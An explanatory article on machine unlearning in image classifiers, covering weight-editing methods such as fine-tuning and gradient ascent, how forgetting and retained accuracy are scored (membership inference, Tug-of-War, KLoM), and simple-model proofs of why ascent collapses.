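# Forgetting, Retained Accuracy and Collapse in Machine Unlearning That Edits Network Weights

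## Removing training data by changing a network's weights

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training examples' influence from a trained model, ideally with much less computation than training a new one. In a typical research case, a neural network sorts small photographs into 100 categories, such as rockets, couches and aquarium fish, and its owner has to delete some of the photographs it was trained on. These might be all 500 pictures of rockets, or 250 pictures of couches whose photographer has withdrawn consent. Erasing the files does not remove their influence on the network. The owner wants a network that behaves as if it had never been trained on them, yet still sorts everything else correctly. Privacy law is the usual motive, since regulations such as the European Union's GDPR let people demand the deletion of their data. Owners may also want to remove the influence of mislabelled,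 poisoned or biased examples.

### Weights, gradients and the reference model

A neural network computes its answer from the pixels of an image and from a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. ResNet-18, a common choice in this research, has about 11 million of them. The output is one probability per category, and the category with the highest probability is the answer. The loss measures how wrong the output is on an image with a known label. It is close to zero when the right label has nearly all of the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. The gradient of the loss lists, weight by weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. A training step moves every weight a short way against the gradient, so that the loss falls:

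$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the average loss on a batch of images and $\eta$ for the step size. In *CoUn*, which introduces an unlearning method of that name, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) passed through the training images 182 times in batches of 256, taking more than 30,000 steps. Each image contributes to 182 of those steps, and each step changes weights that the network also uses for every other image. No weight belongs to a single image, so there is no obvious part of the network to delete when removing one.

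*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 18 unlearning methods, defines the usual terms. The original model is the network before any deletion. The forget set contains the examples to remove, and the retain set contains all the other training examples. The retrained model is a network trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and it serves as the reference for correct unlearning. An unlearning method is meant to produce a network that performs like the retrained model, with less computation than retraining requires.

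### The CIFAR images and four kinds of request

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32×32-pixel colour photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created both, and Krizhevsky describes their layout in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), each with 5,000 training images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. These classes are sorted into 20 groups of five, and every image also has a coarse label that identifies its group. One group contains rockets, lawn-mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors.

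The accuracy that counts as correct on the forget set depends on how that set relates to these labels, which varies between deletion requests.

When a whole class is removed, the right forget accuracy is near zero, because a network retrained without that class almost never predicts it. Each training step on an image raises the probability of that image's label and lowers the combined probability of the other labels. If the training set contains no trucks, "truck" is always among those other labels. Khalil, Setayesh and Li trained a CIFAR-10 network without trucks and tested it on the deleted trucks. It labelled none of them as trucks, 69% as automobiles and about 13% each as airplanes and ships. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar result on CIFAR-100, where retrained models scored 0% on the deleted class and roughly 70% or 78% on the remaining classes, depending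 on the architecture.

It is badly wrong for a random selection of images. When Khalil and colleagues deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10 instead, the retrained model still labelled 97% of the deleted trucks correctly, because it had thousands of other trucks to learn from. The retrained model has seen neither the deleted images nor the test images, but it has learned from others of the same kinds, so its accuracy on the two sets should match. After a random tenth of CIFAR-100 was removed, accuracy was 75.7% on the deleted images and 75.6% on the test images. After a random half was removed, both fell to between 68% and 69%. The original model labels nearly all of its training images correctly, so unlearning a random tenth of CIFAR-100 means lowering accuracy on those images from nearly 100% to only about 76%.

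A part-class request removes some members of a class and keeps the rest. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, deleted half of the CIFAR-100 couches. Their retrained model scored 47.4% on the deleted couches and 49.6% on test couches, but 72.1% across the whole test set, so couches are evidently hard to recognise. Using overall test accuracy as the target for the deleted couches would set it about 25 percentage points too high.

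Subclass requests give the least predictable targets. The network learns only the 20 coarse labels of CIFAR-100, and the request removes one of the five classes that share a label. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) retrained such a network without rockets, and it gave the correct coarse label to only 11% of rocket images. A network retrained without pictures of the sea gave the correct coarse label to 91% of them, probably because the sea looks much like the clouds, plains and mountains in its group, whereas a rocket looks little like a tractor, which is in the same group as rockets.

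In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) accept the retrained model as the target for privacy requests, but they aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, which they consider more suitable when the data carry social bias or offensive content. The choice of target matters a great deal for an easy subclass such as the sea, where a network that labels 91% of the images correctly has forgotten them perfectly by the first standard but hardly at all by the second.

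### Editing the weights, and the alternatives

A parameter-based method changes the weights of the original model. The simplest version, fine-tuning, continues ordinary training on the retain set and relies on the influence of the forget set to fade. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the training step on the forget set, so that the loss on those images rises. Random relabelling gives the forgotten images arbitrary labels and trains on them. Cadet and colleagues, following an earlier survey, classify relabelling as a change to the data, but it is also a parameter-based method because the new labels have no effect until further training changes the weights. Other methods involve no further training. For example, Foster and colleagues propose estimating which weights matter unusually much to the forget set and shrinking them.

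Approximate methods are attractive because they are much faster than retraining. In the couch experiment, retraining took Dolgova and Stich 1,559 seconds, fine-tuning about 159 and gradient ascent 1.8. But retraining is exact, which guarantees that nothing in the new weights derives from the deleted images, since they weren't used in the new training run. Cadet and colleagues point out that approximate methods have no such guarantee and that only testing can show whether they worked.

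Sharded training is an attempt to keep the guarantee and lower the price. The best-known scheme, SISA (for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated"), splits the training set into separate shards, trains one network on each and combines their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only on the shard that held the image. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, show why the saving is fragile. If $B$ deletions fall at random among $S$ shards, they affect on average

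$$S\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{B}\right)$$

of them. With ten shards, one deletion costs a tenth of full retraining, but 20 scattered deletions already hit almost nine shards, and 250 couches would in all likelihood hit all ten. More shards would help, except that each network would then learn from fewer images and become less accurate. The owner must also have set the scheme up before training the first model. Tavory and colleagues offer a different exact design, in which a frozen component sorts inputs into bins, each bin stores sums and counts of prediction errors, and deleting an example is a subtraction. This works only because the predictor has that form from the start. It is no help to the owner of an ordinary trained network.

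Another approach is to leave the weights unchanged and alter the network's inputs or outputs. A filter that suppresses the answer "rocket" would immediately reduce measured accuracy on rockets to zero. But the weights would still encode everything they did before about rockets, and anyone with a copy of them could remove the filter.

### Stability and plasticity

A difficulty similar to that of editing weights arose earlier in research on continual learning, which studies systems that learn one task after another. Such a system has to change enough to learn the new task but stay constant enough to keep the old ones. Stephen Grossberg, a theorist of learning in brains and artificial networks, described this around 1980 as the stability-plasticity dilemma. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe it could be. They trained a small network on sums that involve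 the number one, then on sums that involve the number two, and the second round of training erased what the network had learned in the first. This effect became known as catastrophic forgetting. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that researchers usually measure it as the drop in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones.

In that setting forgetting is simply a loss. Unlearning makes it the purpose of the exercise for some of the data, while it remains a loss for all the rest. Plasticity now means the capacity of the weights to change enough to carry out a request to forget, and stability means keeping the abilities that came from the retain set. (Papers on optimization use "stability" for something else, namely whether weights stay near their starting point under repeated steps. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) uses it in that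 sense.)

Fine-tuning uses catastrophic forgetting, normally a defect, to remove data. This worked very well on the CIFAR-10 trucks. After fine-tuning on the other nine classes, Khalil and colleagues' network labelled none of the trucks as trucks and 70% of them as automobiles, nearly the same as the retrained model. When the deleted data were a random tenth of CIFAR-100, the same method left forget accuracy at 83.6%, about eight points above the retrained model. The retain set still contained every class, so training on it reinforced much of what the network had learned from the deleted images.

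Many methods therefore push on both sets at once. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, write the common form of the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \lambda L_R(\theta) - L_F(\theta)$$

where $L_R$ is the loss on the retain set, $L_F$ is the loss on the forget set and $\lambda$ sets how much retention counts. A step that lowers $J$ is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\left(\lambda\nabla L_R(\theta) - \nabla L_F(\theta)\right)$$

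The first term in the brackets is ordinary training on the retained images, and the second is gradient ascent on the forgotten ones. If the two gradients involve quite different directions in weight space, the step can achieve both aims. If they point the same way, because the images resemble one another and depend on the same internal features, the two terms partly cancel.

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which the forget and retain data are identical and damage to the retained data is unavoidable. With $L_F = L_R = L$, the bracket in the formula reduces to $(\lambda - 1)\nabla L$. The network then trains further on everything if $\lambda$ is above 1, forgets everything if $\lambda$ is below 1, and does not change if $\lambda$ is exactly 1. Real requests are less extreme, but deleted couches are still similar enough to retained couches for the two terms to interfere.

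### Failures that are easy to confuse

Owners most fear catastrophic collapse, a severe loss of accuracy on retained and new data. Foster and colleagues recorded a clear example with Fisher forgetting, an earlier method that adds noise to the weights according to their estimated importance. When they used it to remove the rocket class of CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to zero on rockets and to 1.2% on everything else, about what random guessing among 100 classes would achieve. The retrained model scored 72.8% on the other classes. Fisher forgetting also took about 16 times as long as retraining.

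Over-forgetting is a narrower error, in which the network performs worse on the forget set than the retrained model does but may otherwise work well. When the same researchers used a relabelling method to make a network forget 100 random CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on those images fell to 59%, against 94% for the retrained model, while accuracy on the retained data was 90.2%, against 91.5%. Over-forgetting is a privacy problem, though it can look like especially thorough deletion, because conspicuous errors on particular images can reveal that somebody asked for their removal. Researchers call this the Streisand effect. Under-forgetting is the opposite error, in which the network still treats the forget set more like training data than the retrained model does. One example is the 83.6% that fine-tuning left on CIFAR-100.

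Plasticity collapse, as Shi and colleagues define it, occurs over a series of unlearning requests. The model's overall usefulness holds steady, but later requests produce less and less forgetting, or data from earlier requests become recognisable again without any renewed training on them. A network that has lost its general accuracy therefore does not meet the definition, however poorly it forgets. The term also differs from "loss of plasticity" in continual learning, which means a declining ability to learn new tasks.

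Neural collapse is a regular pattern in the internal features of well-trained classifiers, not a failure. The features of each class's images cluster tightly around a common point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. *POUR* (2025) builds an unlearning method on this geometry.

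## How forgetting and retained accuracy are scored

Low accuracy on the deleted images can mean successful forgetting, over-forgetting or collapse of the whole network, so researchers record at least three accuracies. Retain accuracy is the share of retained training images that the network labels correctly. Forget accuracy is the same share for the deleted images, and test accuracy is the share for images outside the training set. Many papers instead report unlearning accuracy, which is one minus forget accuracy. A network that labels 76% of the deleted images correctly has an unlearning accuracy of 24%.

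### Why the retrained model is the target

Patel and Qiu (2025) warn in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* that a better unlearning accuracy is one closer to the retrained model's. The metric's name suggests that higher is better, and results tables, including theirs, often mark it with an upward arrow. When they deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-100, the retrained model had an unlearning accuracy of 24.9%. The highest figure in their comparison was 31.2%, from an earlier method called Scissor Hands, which over-forgot by about six points relative to retraining.

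A method can also maximise unlearning accuracy simply by ruining the network, which Fisher forgetting did when it removed the rockets. Milder over-unlearning can undo the privacy gain. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model until it had memorised 100 random strings, then tried to make it forget them. Unlearning worked best after two passes. By the tenth, an attacker could identify the strings as reliably as before unlearning began. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to over-unlearning, which gave the strings conspicuously large losses.

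For a random forget set, theory supplies the target without any retraining. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove that the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, $A_F$, and its accuracy on new data, $A_T$, satisfy

$$\Pr\left(|A_T - A_F| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-2|F|\epsilon^2\right)$$

where $|F|$ is the number of deleted images. Cadet and colleagues deleted 4,250 images from CIFAR-100. For a set of that size, the chance of a gap above about 2 percentage points is at most 5%. With only 100 deleted images the same guarantee covers gaps above about 14 points, so a small request leaves a lot of room for luck. Some methods use this target directly. SCRUB, which alternates between steps that forget and steps that repair, stops when forget accuracy comes close to accuracy on held-out images of the same kind. The theorem gives no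 such target for a whole class or a subclass.

Most evaluations compare the outputs of the unlearned and retrained networks rather than their weights. Hayes and colleagues regard distance between weights as hard to interpret, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and two training runs on the same data end at different weights.

### Membership inference

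Accuracy measures only whether the top label is right, so a network scores the same whether it gives a deleted image's correct label a probability of 60% or 99.9%. Membership inference uses this difference, because the higher probability would suggest that the network had trained on that image.

Cadet and colleagues use a simple version of the attack. They compute the network's loss on the deleted images and on an equal number of images that it never trained on. They fit a classifier to tell the two groups apart using only the loss, and measure its accuracy on images not used to fit it. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100 the attack reached 73% against the original model and 49% against the retrained one. Cadet and colleagues convert the attack accuracy $a$ into "indiscernibility", $1-|2a-1|$, which equals 1 when the attacker can only guess.

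Other versions of the membership test have different passing scores. One trains the classifier to separate retained images from test images, then reports the share of deleted images it classes as test images. Patel and Qiu's figures appear to be of this kind. After they deleted a random tenth of the data, their retrained models scored 13% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100. A membership score is therefore hard to interpret without the retrained model's score for comparison.

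Both versions apply one rule to every image, but some images, such as an ordinary photograph of a truck, may have a low loss whether or not the network trained on them. Cadet and colleagues ran their attack on ten models retrained without the forget set, and it still assigned 10% of the deleted images to the forget set all ten times. Independent coin flips would do that for about 0.1% of them, so the attack was evidently responding to something about the images themselves.

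Hayes and colleagues built a stronger test, U-LiRA (unlearning likelihood ratio attack), which makes a separate decision rule for each image. They trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each network unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from one class. Half of the resulting 10,240 networks served to build the attack and the other half as its targets. For each image, the attack proceeds as follows:

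1. Record the probability $p$ of the correct label in 128 networks that trained on the image and then unlearned it, and in 128 that never trained on it.
2. Convert each probability to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and fit a bell curve to each group.
3. Take the same measurement, $o$, from the target network and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

$$\Pr(\text{forgotten}) = \frac{N(o;\mu_F,\sigma_F^2)}{N(o;\mu_F,\sigma_F^2)+N(o;\mu_U,\sigma_U^2)}$$

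$F$ labels the curve for networks that unlearned the image, and $U$ labels the curve for networks that never saw it. If unlearning were perfect, the curves would coincide and the answer would always be one half.

Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the best of the simpler attacks both exceeded 78% accuracy. The two strongest unlearning methods reduced the simpler attack's accuracy to below 55%, but the attacker's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large with U-LiRA. The ranking of the methods was much the same under both attacks, so the simpler attack is still useful for comparing methods, though it is a poor guide to how private any of them is.

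U-LiRA compares forgotten images only with unseen ones, a limit that *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also points out. The comparison therefore misses any harm to people whose data stay in the training set. When Hayes and colleagues checked retained images separately, they found that one form of descent-ascent had made the attack more successful on nearly 70% of them.

A ruined network can also get the same score as a perfectly unlearned one. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) consider a method that turns every network into one with the same constant output. Every measurement then falls on the peak of the "forgotten" curve, so the attacker calls every image forgotten. The attacker is right about all the forgotten images and wrong about all the unseen ones, which gives 50%, the score of perfect unlearning. They also got gradient ascent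 close to 50% on CIFAR-10 just by raising the step size until accuracy on held-out images had dropped by about 20%.

### Combining the measurements

Since every single measurement has a loophole, researchers combine several. The average gap is the simplest combination. For $k$ measures $m_1,\dots,m_k$, an unlearned model $U$ and a retrained model $R$, it is

$$\text{Average gap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|m_i(U)-m_i(R)\right|$$

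Patel and Qiu average the gaps in unlearning accuracy, test accuracy, retain accuracy and membership inference. For fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, these gaps were 22.9, 0.6, 0.0 and 40.6 points, which average 16.0. Membership inference contributed nearly two thirds of the total, so leaving it out would have roughly halved the average.

Retention Deviation, which Cadet and colleagues use, adds up relative errors in the three accuracies:

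$$\text{RetDev} = \left|\frac{RA_U}{RA_R}-1\right| + \left|\frac{FA_U}{FA_R}-1\right| + \left|\frac{TA_U}{TA_R}-1\right|$$

$RA$, $FA$ and $TA$ are retain, forget and test accuracy, and a score of 0 means a perfect match with the retrained model. Because the score divides by the retrained model's accuracy, a ten-point error counts for more when that accuracy is low. When the request is to forget a whole class, the retrained model's forget accuracy is usually zero, so the score is undefined.

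The Tug-of-War score, or ToW, comes from *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024). It multiplies instead of adding:

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_F)(1-\Delta_R)(1-\Delta_T)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget, retain or test set, as *LoReUn* (2025) states. The product is 1 if the accuracies match on all three sets and 0 if the difference on any set is 1. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) introduced ToW-MIA, a variant that replaces the difference in forget-set accuracy with a difference in membership inference. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports both.

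The choice among these formulas is largely a matter of taste. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports the results of a public competition, notes that the field has hardly discussed how to aggregate and that no option is clearly better in advance.

Cadet and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 illustrate the scores. Masked Small Gradients resets the weights with the smallest gradients and then trains on the retain set. The ToW values below are calculated from the rounded accuracies.

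| Model | Retain | Forget | Test | Attack accuracy | RetDev | ToW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

For the original model, the gaps are 0.43 on the forget set, 0.02 on the retain set and 0.01 on the test set, so ToW is 0.57 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.55. For Masked Small Gradients, ToW is 0.83 × 0.91 × 0.83, or about 0.63, and for fine-tuning it is 1.00 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97.

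The original model and Masked Small Gradients get fairly similar results on both combined scores, though their faults are opposite. The original has forgotten nothing and kept its full accuracy. Masked Small Gradients has over-forgotten and lost 17 points of test accuracy, but it still passes the membership test because it performs equally badly on deleted and unseen images. An owner worried about privacy would choose a different network from an owner worried about accuracy, but neither could choose from the combined score alone.

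The scores also need to be compared with what a model would get without unlearning, which varies by dataset. In Patel and Qiu's CIFAR-10 experiment, fine-tuning left forget accuracy at 99.2%, against 94.8% for the retrained model. The fine-tuned model had forgotten almost nothing, yet its accuracies give a ToW of about 0.95. On CIFAR-100, the same method forgets similarly little but gets about 0.77, because retraining lowers forget accuracy much further. A ToW of 0.95 is therefore a strong result on CIFAR-100 but very little evidence of forgetting on CIFAR-10.

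### The Pareto frontier

One alternative is to score forgetting and retention separately. A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method does at least as well on both measures and better on one. Cadet and colleagues measure Retention Deviation, where lower is better, and indiscernibility, where higher is better. They sort the methods by Retention Deviation and discard each one that another method beats in this sense.

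A method can be on the frontier because of a very small lead on one metric, even if it does much worse on the other. Among the three unretrained networks in the table, Masked Small Gradients would be on the frontier because its indiscernibility is 1.00 and fine-tuning's is 0.99, although its Retention Deviation is 14 times as large. It drops off the frontier only when the comparison includes a pruning method with the same indiscernibility and a lower Retention Deviation of 0.32.

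Most methods can produce many networks, depending on their settings. In *Controllable Machine Unlearning via Gradient Pivoting*, Hwang and Lim (2025) argue that the average gap assesses one outcome and ignores how much choice a method offers, and they propose hypervolume instead. With two measures, each network defines a rectangle from the origin to its pair of scores, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. If one setting scores 0.9 for retention and 0.5 for forgetting, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8, the area is 0.45 + 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.63. The definition assumes that higher is always better on both axes. If the forgetting axis is raw unlearning accuracy, over-forgetting increases the area, so the measure needs an axis based on distance from retraining.

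### Comparing distributions of networks

Training is random, so the formal standard for unlearning compares distributions of networks. An unlearning method meets it, for small constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if every set $O$ of possible networks satisfies

$$\Pr[U\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in O]+\delta$$

and the same inequality holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. Nobody can check this directly over millions of weights. Georgiev and colleagues devised KLoM (KL divergence of margins) as a practical substitute that works on outputs, one image at a time. The margin is a number that measures how strongly a network favours the correct label over the others.

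To compute KLoM, they retrain 100 networks without the forget set, and they train another 100 on everything and apply the unlearning method to each. For every image they sort the margins from each group into 20 bins. If $P_b$ is the share of retrained networks in bin $b$ and $Q_b$ the share of unlearned networks, then

$$\text{KLoM}(x)=\sum_b P_b\ln\frac{P_b}{Q_b}$$

A score of 0 means the two histograms match. An empty bin would break the formula, so Georgiev and colleagues give it a share of 0.00001 if the same bin in the other histogram is not empty. This caps the score at about 12. They calculate KLoM separately for forgotten, retained and held-out images. The constant network that passes U-LiRA fails on KLoM because its margins are very different from those of retrained networks.

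KLoM requires 100 retrained networks for each forget set, so it is useful for research but not for an owner with one deletion request. Its scores also need to be compared with those of the original, unedited model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested KLoM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after removing 10% of the training images. The original model's 95th-percentile scores were similar on the deleted digits (1.79) and the retained ones (1.65), because so many digits are near-duplicates of others. Any method that barely changed the network would therefore seem to succeed. Like all the scores described so far, KLoM measures only outputs, so information that remains in the network's internal features requires separate tests.

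### What averages hide

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with equal numbers of test images. If unlearning cut accuracy on five of them from 75% to zero, overall test accuracy would fall by only 3.75 points. This could happen if the deletion mainly damaged classes resembling the deleted images, and only accuracy by class would reveal it.

Errors on the forget set can cancel out as well. Two networks that each label 55% of the deleted images correctly might agree on as few as 10% of them. Georgiev and colleagues trace such mismatches to a problem they call missing targets. Each image has its own correct loss after retraining, but the method has no access to that value, and different images reach it at different times. Stopping at the right average therefore leaves some images under-forgotten and others over-forgotten. Hayes and colleagues found that every method they tested made some deleted images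 easier to identify than before. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile of KLoM alongside the mean to reveal when a minority of images is handled badly.

Mean accuracy can also hide large differences between training runs. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (Park, Shin and Woo, 2026) applied selective synaptic dampening, Foster and colleagues' weight-shrinking method, to CIFAR-100. After a second round of deletions, mean accuracy on the retained classes was 53.8%, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points, compared with 0.24 for retrained models. A spread that wide suggests that the mean combines networks that kept most of their accuracy with others that lost most of it.

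Averaging accuracy across runs before comparing it with the retrained model can hide how far individual runs miss. Patel and Qiu's method had a mean unlearning accuracy of 5.52% on CIFAR-10, only 0.33 points from the retrained model's 5.19%. But its standard deviation over ten trials was 2.16 points, so a typical run missed by considerably more than 0.33. Averaging the gaps from each run would have shown this. Small leads also deserve suspicion. On CIFAR-100, their method had an average gap of 3.96, against 4.11 for Scissor Hands, but the unlearning accuracy of Scissor Hands alone varied by 1.8 points from run to run.

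Even for a single image, privacy depends on chance. Hayes and colleagues made 100 networks unlearn the same image, changing only the order of the training batches. U-LiRA's average probability that the image had been in the forget set was above 0.9, but it was wrong about ten of the networks.

A score can look good because the researcher used it to choose the settings. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues ran gradient ascent with many step sizes and stopping times to make a network forget just ten random CIFAR-10 images. A few runs seemed to work without harming the network. But they could find those runs only by comparing all the runs with retrained networks, and nothing available beforehand would have identified the right step size or stopping time. They call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion" and recommend choosing the selection rule before measuring the final result.

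Cadet and colleagues tune every method by the same rule. They give each one 300 trials and keep the settings that minimise a weighted sum of its gaps from the retrained model in retain, forget and validation accuracy, plus a penalty for successful membership inference. Then they run those settings on ten original models and report test accuracy on images not used in the search. This treats the methods equally, and the tuning probably explains much of fine-tuning's excellent score in the table. When a random tenth of CIFAR-100 was deleted, fine-tuning's forget accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 23 points in Patel and Qiu's experiment and by eight in Khalil and colleagues', but by almost nothing here. However, the search requires a retrained model, and an owner who had one would not need to unlearn. The results are therefore closer to the best each method can do than to what an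 owner should expect.

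## What proofs on simple models show about collapse

The proofs about gradient ascent concern models far simpler than a ResNet, such as logistic regression and two-layer networks, for which one can calculate exactly where the unlearning steps lead. They point to two separate causes of collapse. The loss that ascent raises has no upper limit, and deleted examples often share features with retained ones. Other proofs show that ascent succeeds under different assumptions.

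### Why ascent does not stop by itself

Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The network computes a raw score for every label, then converts the scores to probabilities. Raising the correct label's score lowers the loss at a rate of $1-p$. In ordinary training, this rate shrinks as the network improves. At $p=0.999$ it is 0.001, so training on that image practically stops.

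Ascent lowers $p$, and the rate grows from 0.5 at $p=0.5$ to 0.999 at $p=0.001$. The rate stays close to 1 however small $p$ becomes, so ascent keeps pushing the outputs just as strongly even when the network already gives the correct label almost no probability. The loss has no maximum. It is 6.9 when $p$ is one in a thousand and 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million.

Language models train on the same loss, one word or word fragment at a time. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) points out that pure ascent on this loss has no stationary point, meaning no setting of the weights at which the steps would stop. In its test, the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps and the model ended up producing noise. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that ascent on cross-entropy can make the weights and gradients of a multilayer network grow without bound.

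A different forgetting loss can slow or stop this growth. The loss in *BLADE* (2026) has a maximum, and its gradient is exactly zero once the output is uncertain enough. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that its loss moves a logistic model away from its starting point exponentially more slowly than ascent does. But the missing upper limit explains only why the loss on deleted images grows without bound, not why the model also gets worse on retained images.

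### How a forget step changes the retained loss

Let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the gradients of the average loss on the forget set and the retain set. A small ascent step adds $\eta g_F$ to the weights. To first order, the retain loss becomes

$$L_R(\theta+\eta g_F)\approx L_R(\theta)+\eta\,g_R\cdot g_F$$

The dot product $g_R\cdot g_F$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. If the sum is positive, a small step that raises the loss on the deleted images also raises it on the retained ones. If it is zero, a small enough step leaves the loss on the retained images almost unchanged.

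Descent-ascent adds a compensating step on the retain set, with weight $\lambda$. The same calculation shows when the combined step lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss. Write $c$ for the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. When $c$ is positive, the step achieves both aims if

$$c<\frac{\|g_F\|}{\lambda\|g_R\|}<\frac{1}{c}$$

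where $\|g\|$ is the length of a gradient. At $c=0.5$, any ratio between 0.5 and 2 will do. At $c=0.95$ the ratio must lie between 0.95 and about 1.05, and it changes as the two gradients grow or shrink during the run. Similar images therefore leave very little room for error in choosing $\lambda$, which is the reason some methods keep rebalancing the two gradients.

If the original model sits exactly at the minimum of the average loss over all its training images when unlearning starts, then $|R|g_R+|F|g_F=0$. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so the first tiny ascent step slightly lowers the retain loss. This improvement is brief because both gradients are close to zero in a well-trained network, so the curvature of the loss soon matters more than its slope. Near a minimum of the retain loss, curvature can only make that loss rise. Most training also includes a penalty on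 large weights, which shifts the minimum, and both gradients can then point the same way from the start.

### Random forget sets

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the failure of ascent to statistical dependence between the two sets. Their theory begins with random forget sets and the bound that links the retrained model's accuracy on deleted images to its accuracy on new ones. For 1,000 deleted images, the probability of a gap of 5 percentage points or more is at most

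$$2\exp(-2\times 1000\times 0.05^2)=2e^{-5}\approx 0.013$$

The retrained model has never seen the deleted images or the test images, so the proof treats the deleted images as 1,000 fresh draws from the same source as the test images. A method that pushes accuracy on a random forget set far below test accuracy has almost certainly failed to match the retrained model.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also make the stronger claim that worsening a network's results on a random forget set inevitably harms its test performance. The bound does not prove this, so it cannot support the argument for collapse. It applies to a network that is independent of the deleted images, whereas an unlearned network has been trained on them and then against them. Foster and colleagues' relabelling experiment is a partial counterexample to the claim, because its network badly over-forgot 100 random images but kept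 nearly all of its retained accuracy.

### A logistic model in which descent-ascent goes the wrong way

It comes from an exactly solvable model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues study a two-class linear classifier with a penalty of strength $\rho$ on large weights, and they replace the logistic loss with the similar but more tractable exponential loss. The examples fall into groups that use separate features, and all examples with a given feature favour the same answer. Suppose that $r$ retained and $f$ deleted examples have the feature, out of $N$ training examples in total. Setting the derivative of each objective to zero gives an equation for the feature's weight $w$:

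$$we^{w}=\frac{r+f}{\rho N}\ \text{(original)},\qquad we^{w}=\frac{r}{\rho|R|}\ \text{(retrained)},\qquad we^{w}=\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{r}{|R|}-\frac{f}{|F|}\right)\ \text{(descent-ascent)}$$

The Lambert function $W(z)$ is the number $w$ for which $we^w=z$, so each solution is $W$ of the right-hand side. The retrained weight depends on how common the feature is among the retained examples, while the descent-ascent weight depends on how much more common it is among them than among the deleted ones. If the forget set is random, the feature is about equally common in both sets, so descent-ascent drives its weight towards zero and erases a feature that retraining would keep.

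The table below applies these formulas to a training set of 10,000 examples, of which the owner deletes 1,000. The feature occurs in 900 retained examples, and $\rho$ is 0.01.

| Deleted examples with the feature | Original weight | Retrained weight | Descent-ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.682 | 1.746 | 1.713 |
| 50 | 1.713 | 1.746 | 1.327 |
| 100 | 1.746 | 1.746 | 0 |
| 102 | 1.747 | 1.746 | −0.259 |
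| 110 | 1.752 | 1.746 | no finite solution |

The order of the three solutions depends on the ratio $f/r$:

- Below $|F|^2/\left(|R|(|F|+N)\right)$, which here means up to 9 deleted examples, descent-ascent moves towards the retrained weight but stops short of it.
- From there up to $|F|/|R|$, or 10 to 99 deleted examples, it moves away from the retrained weight, so doing nothing would be better.
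- Above $|F|/|R|$, it moves in the right direction and overshoots.

At exactly 100 deleted examples, the original and retrained weights are the same, and any movement is an error.

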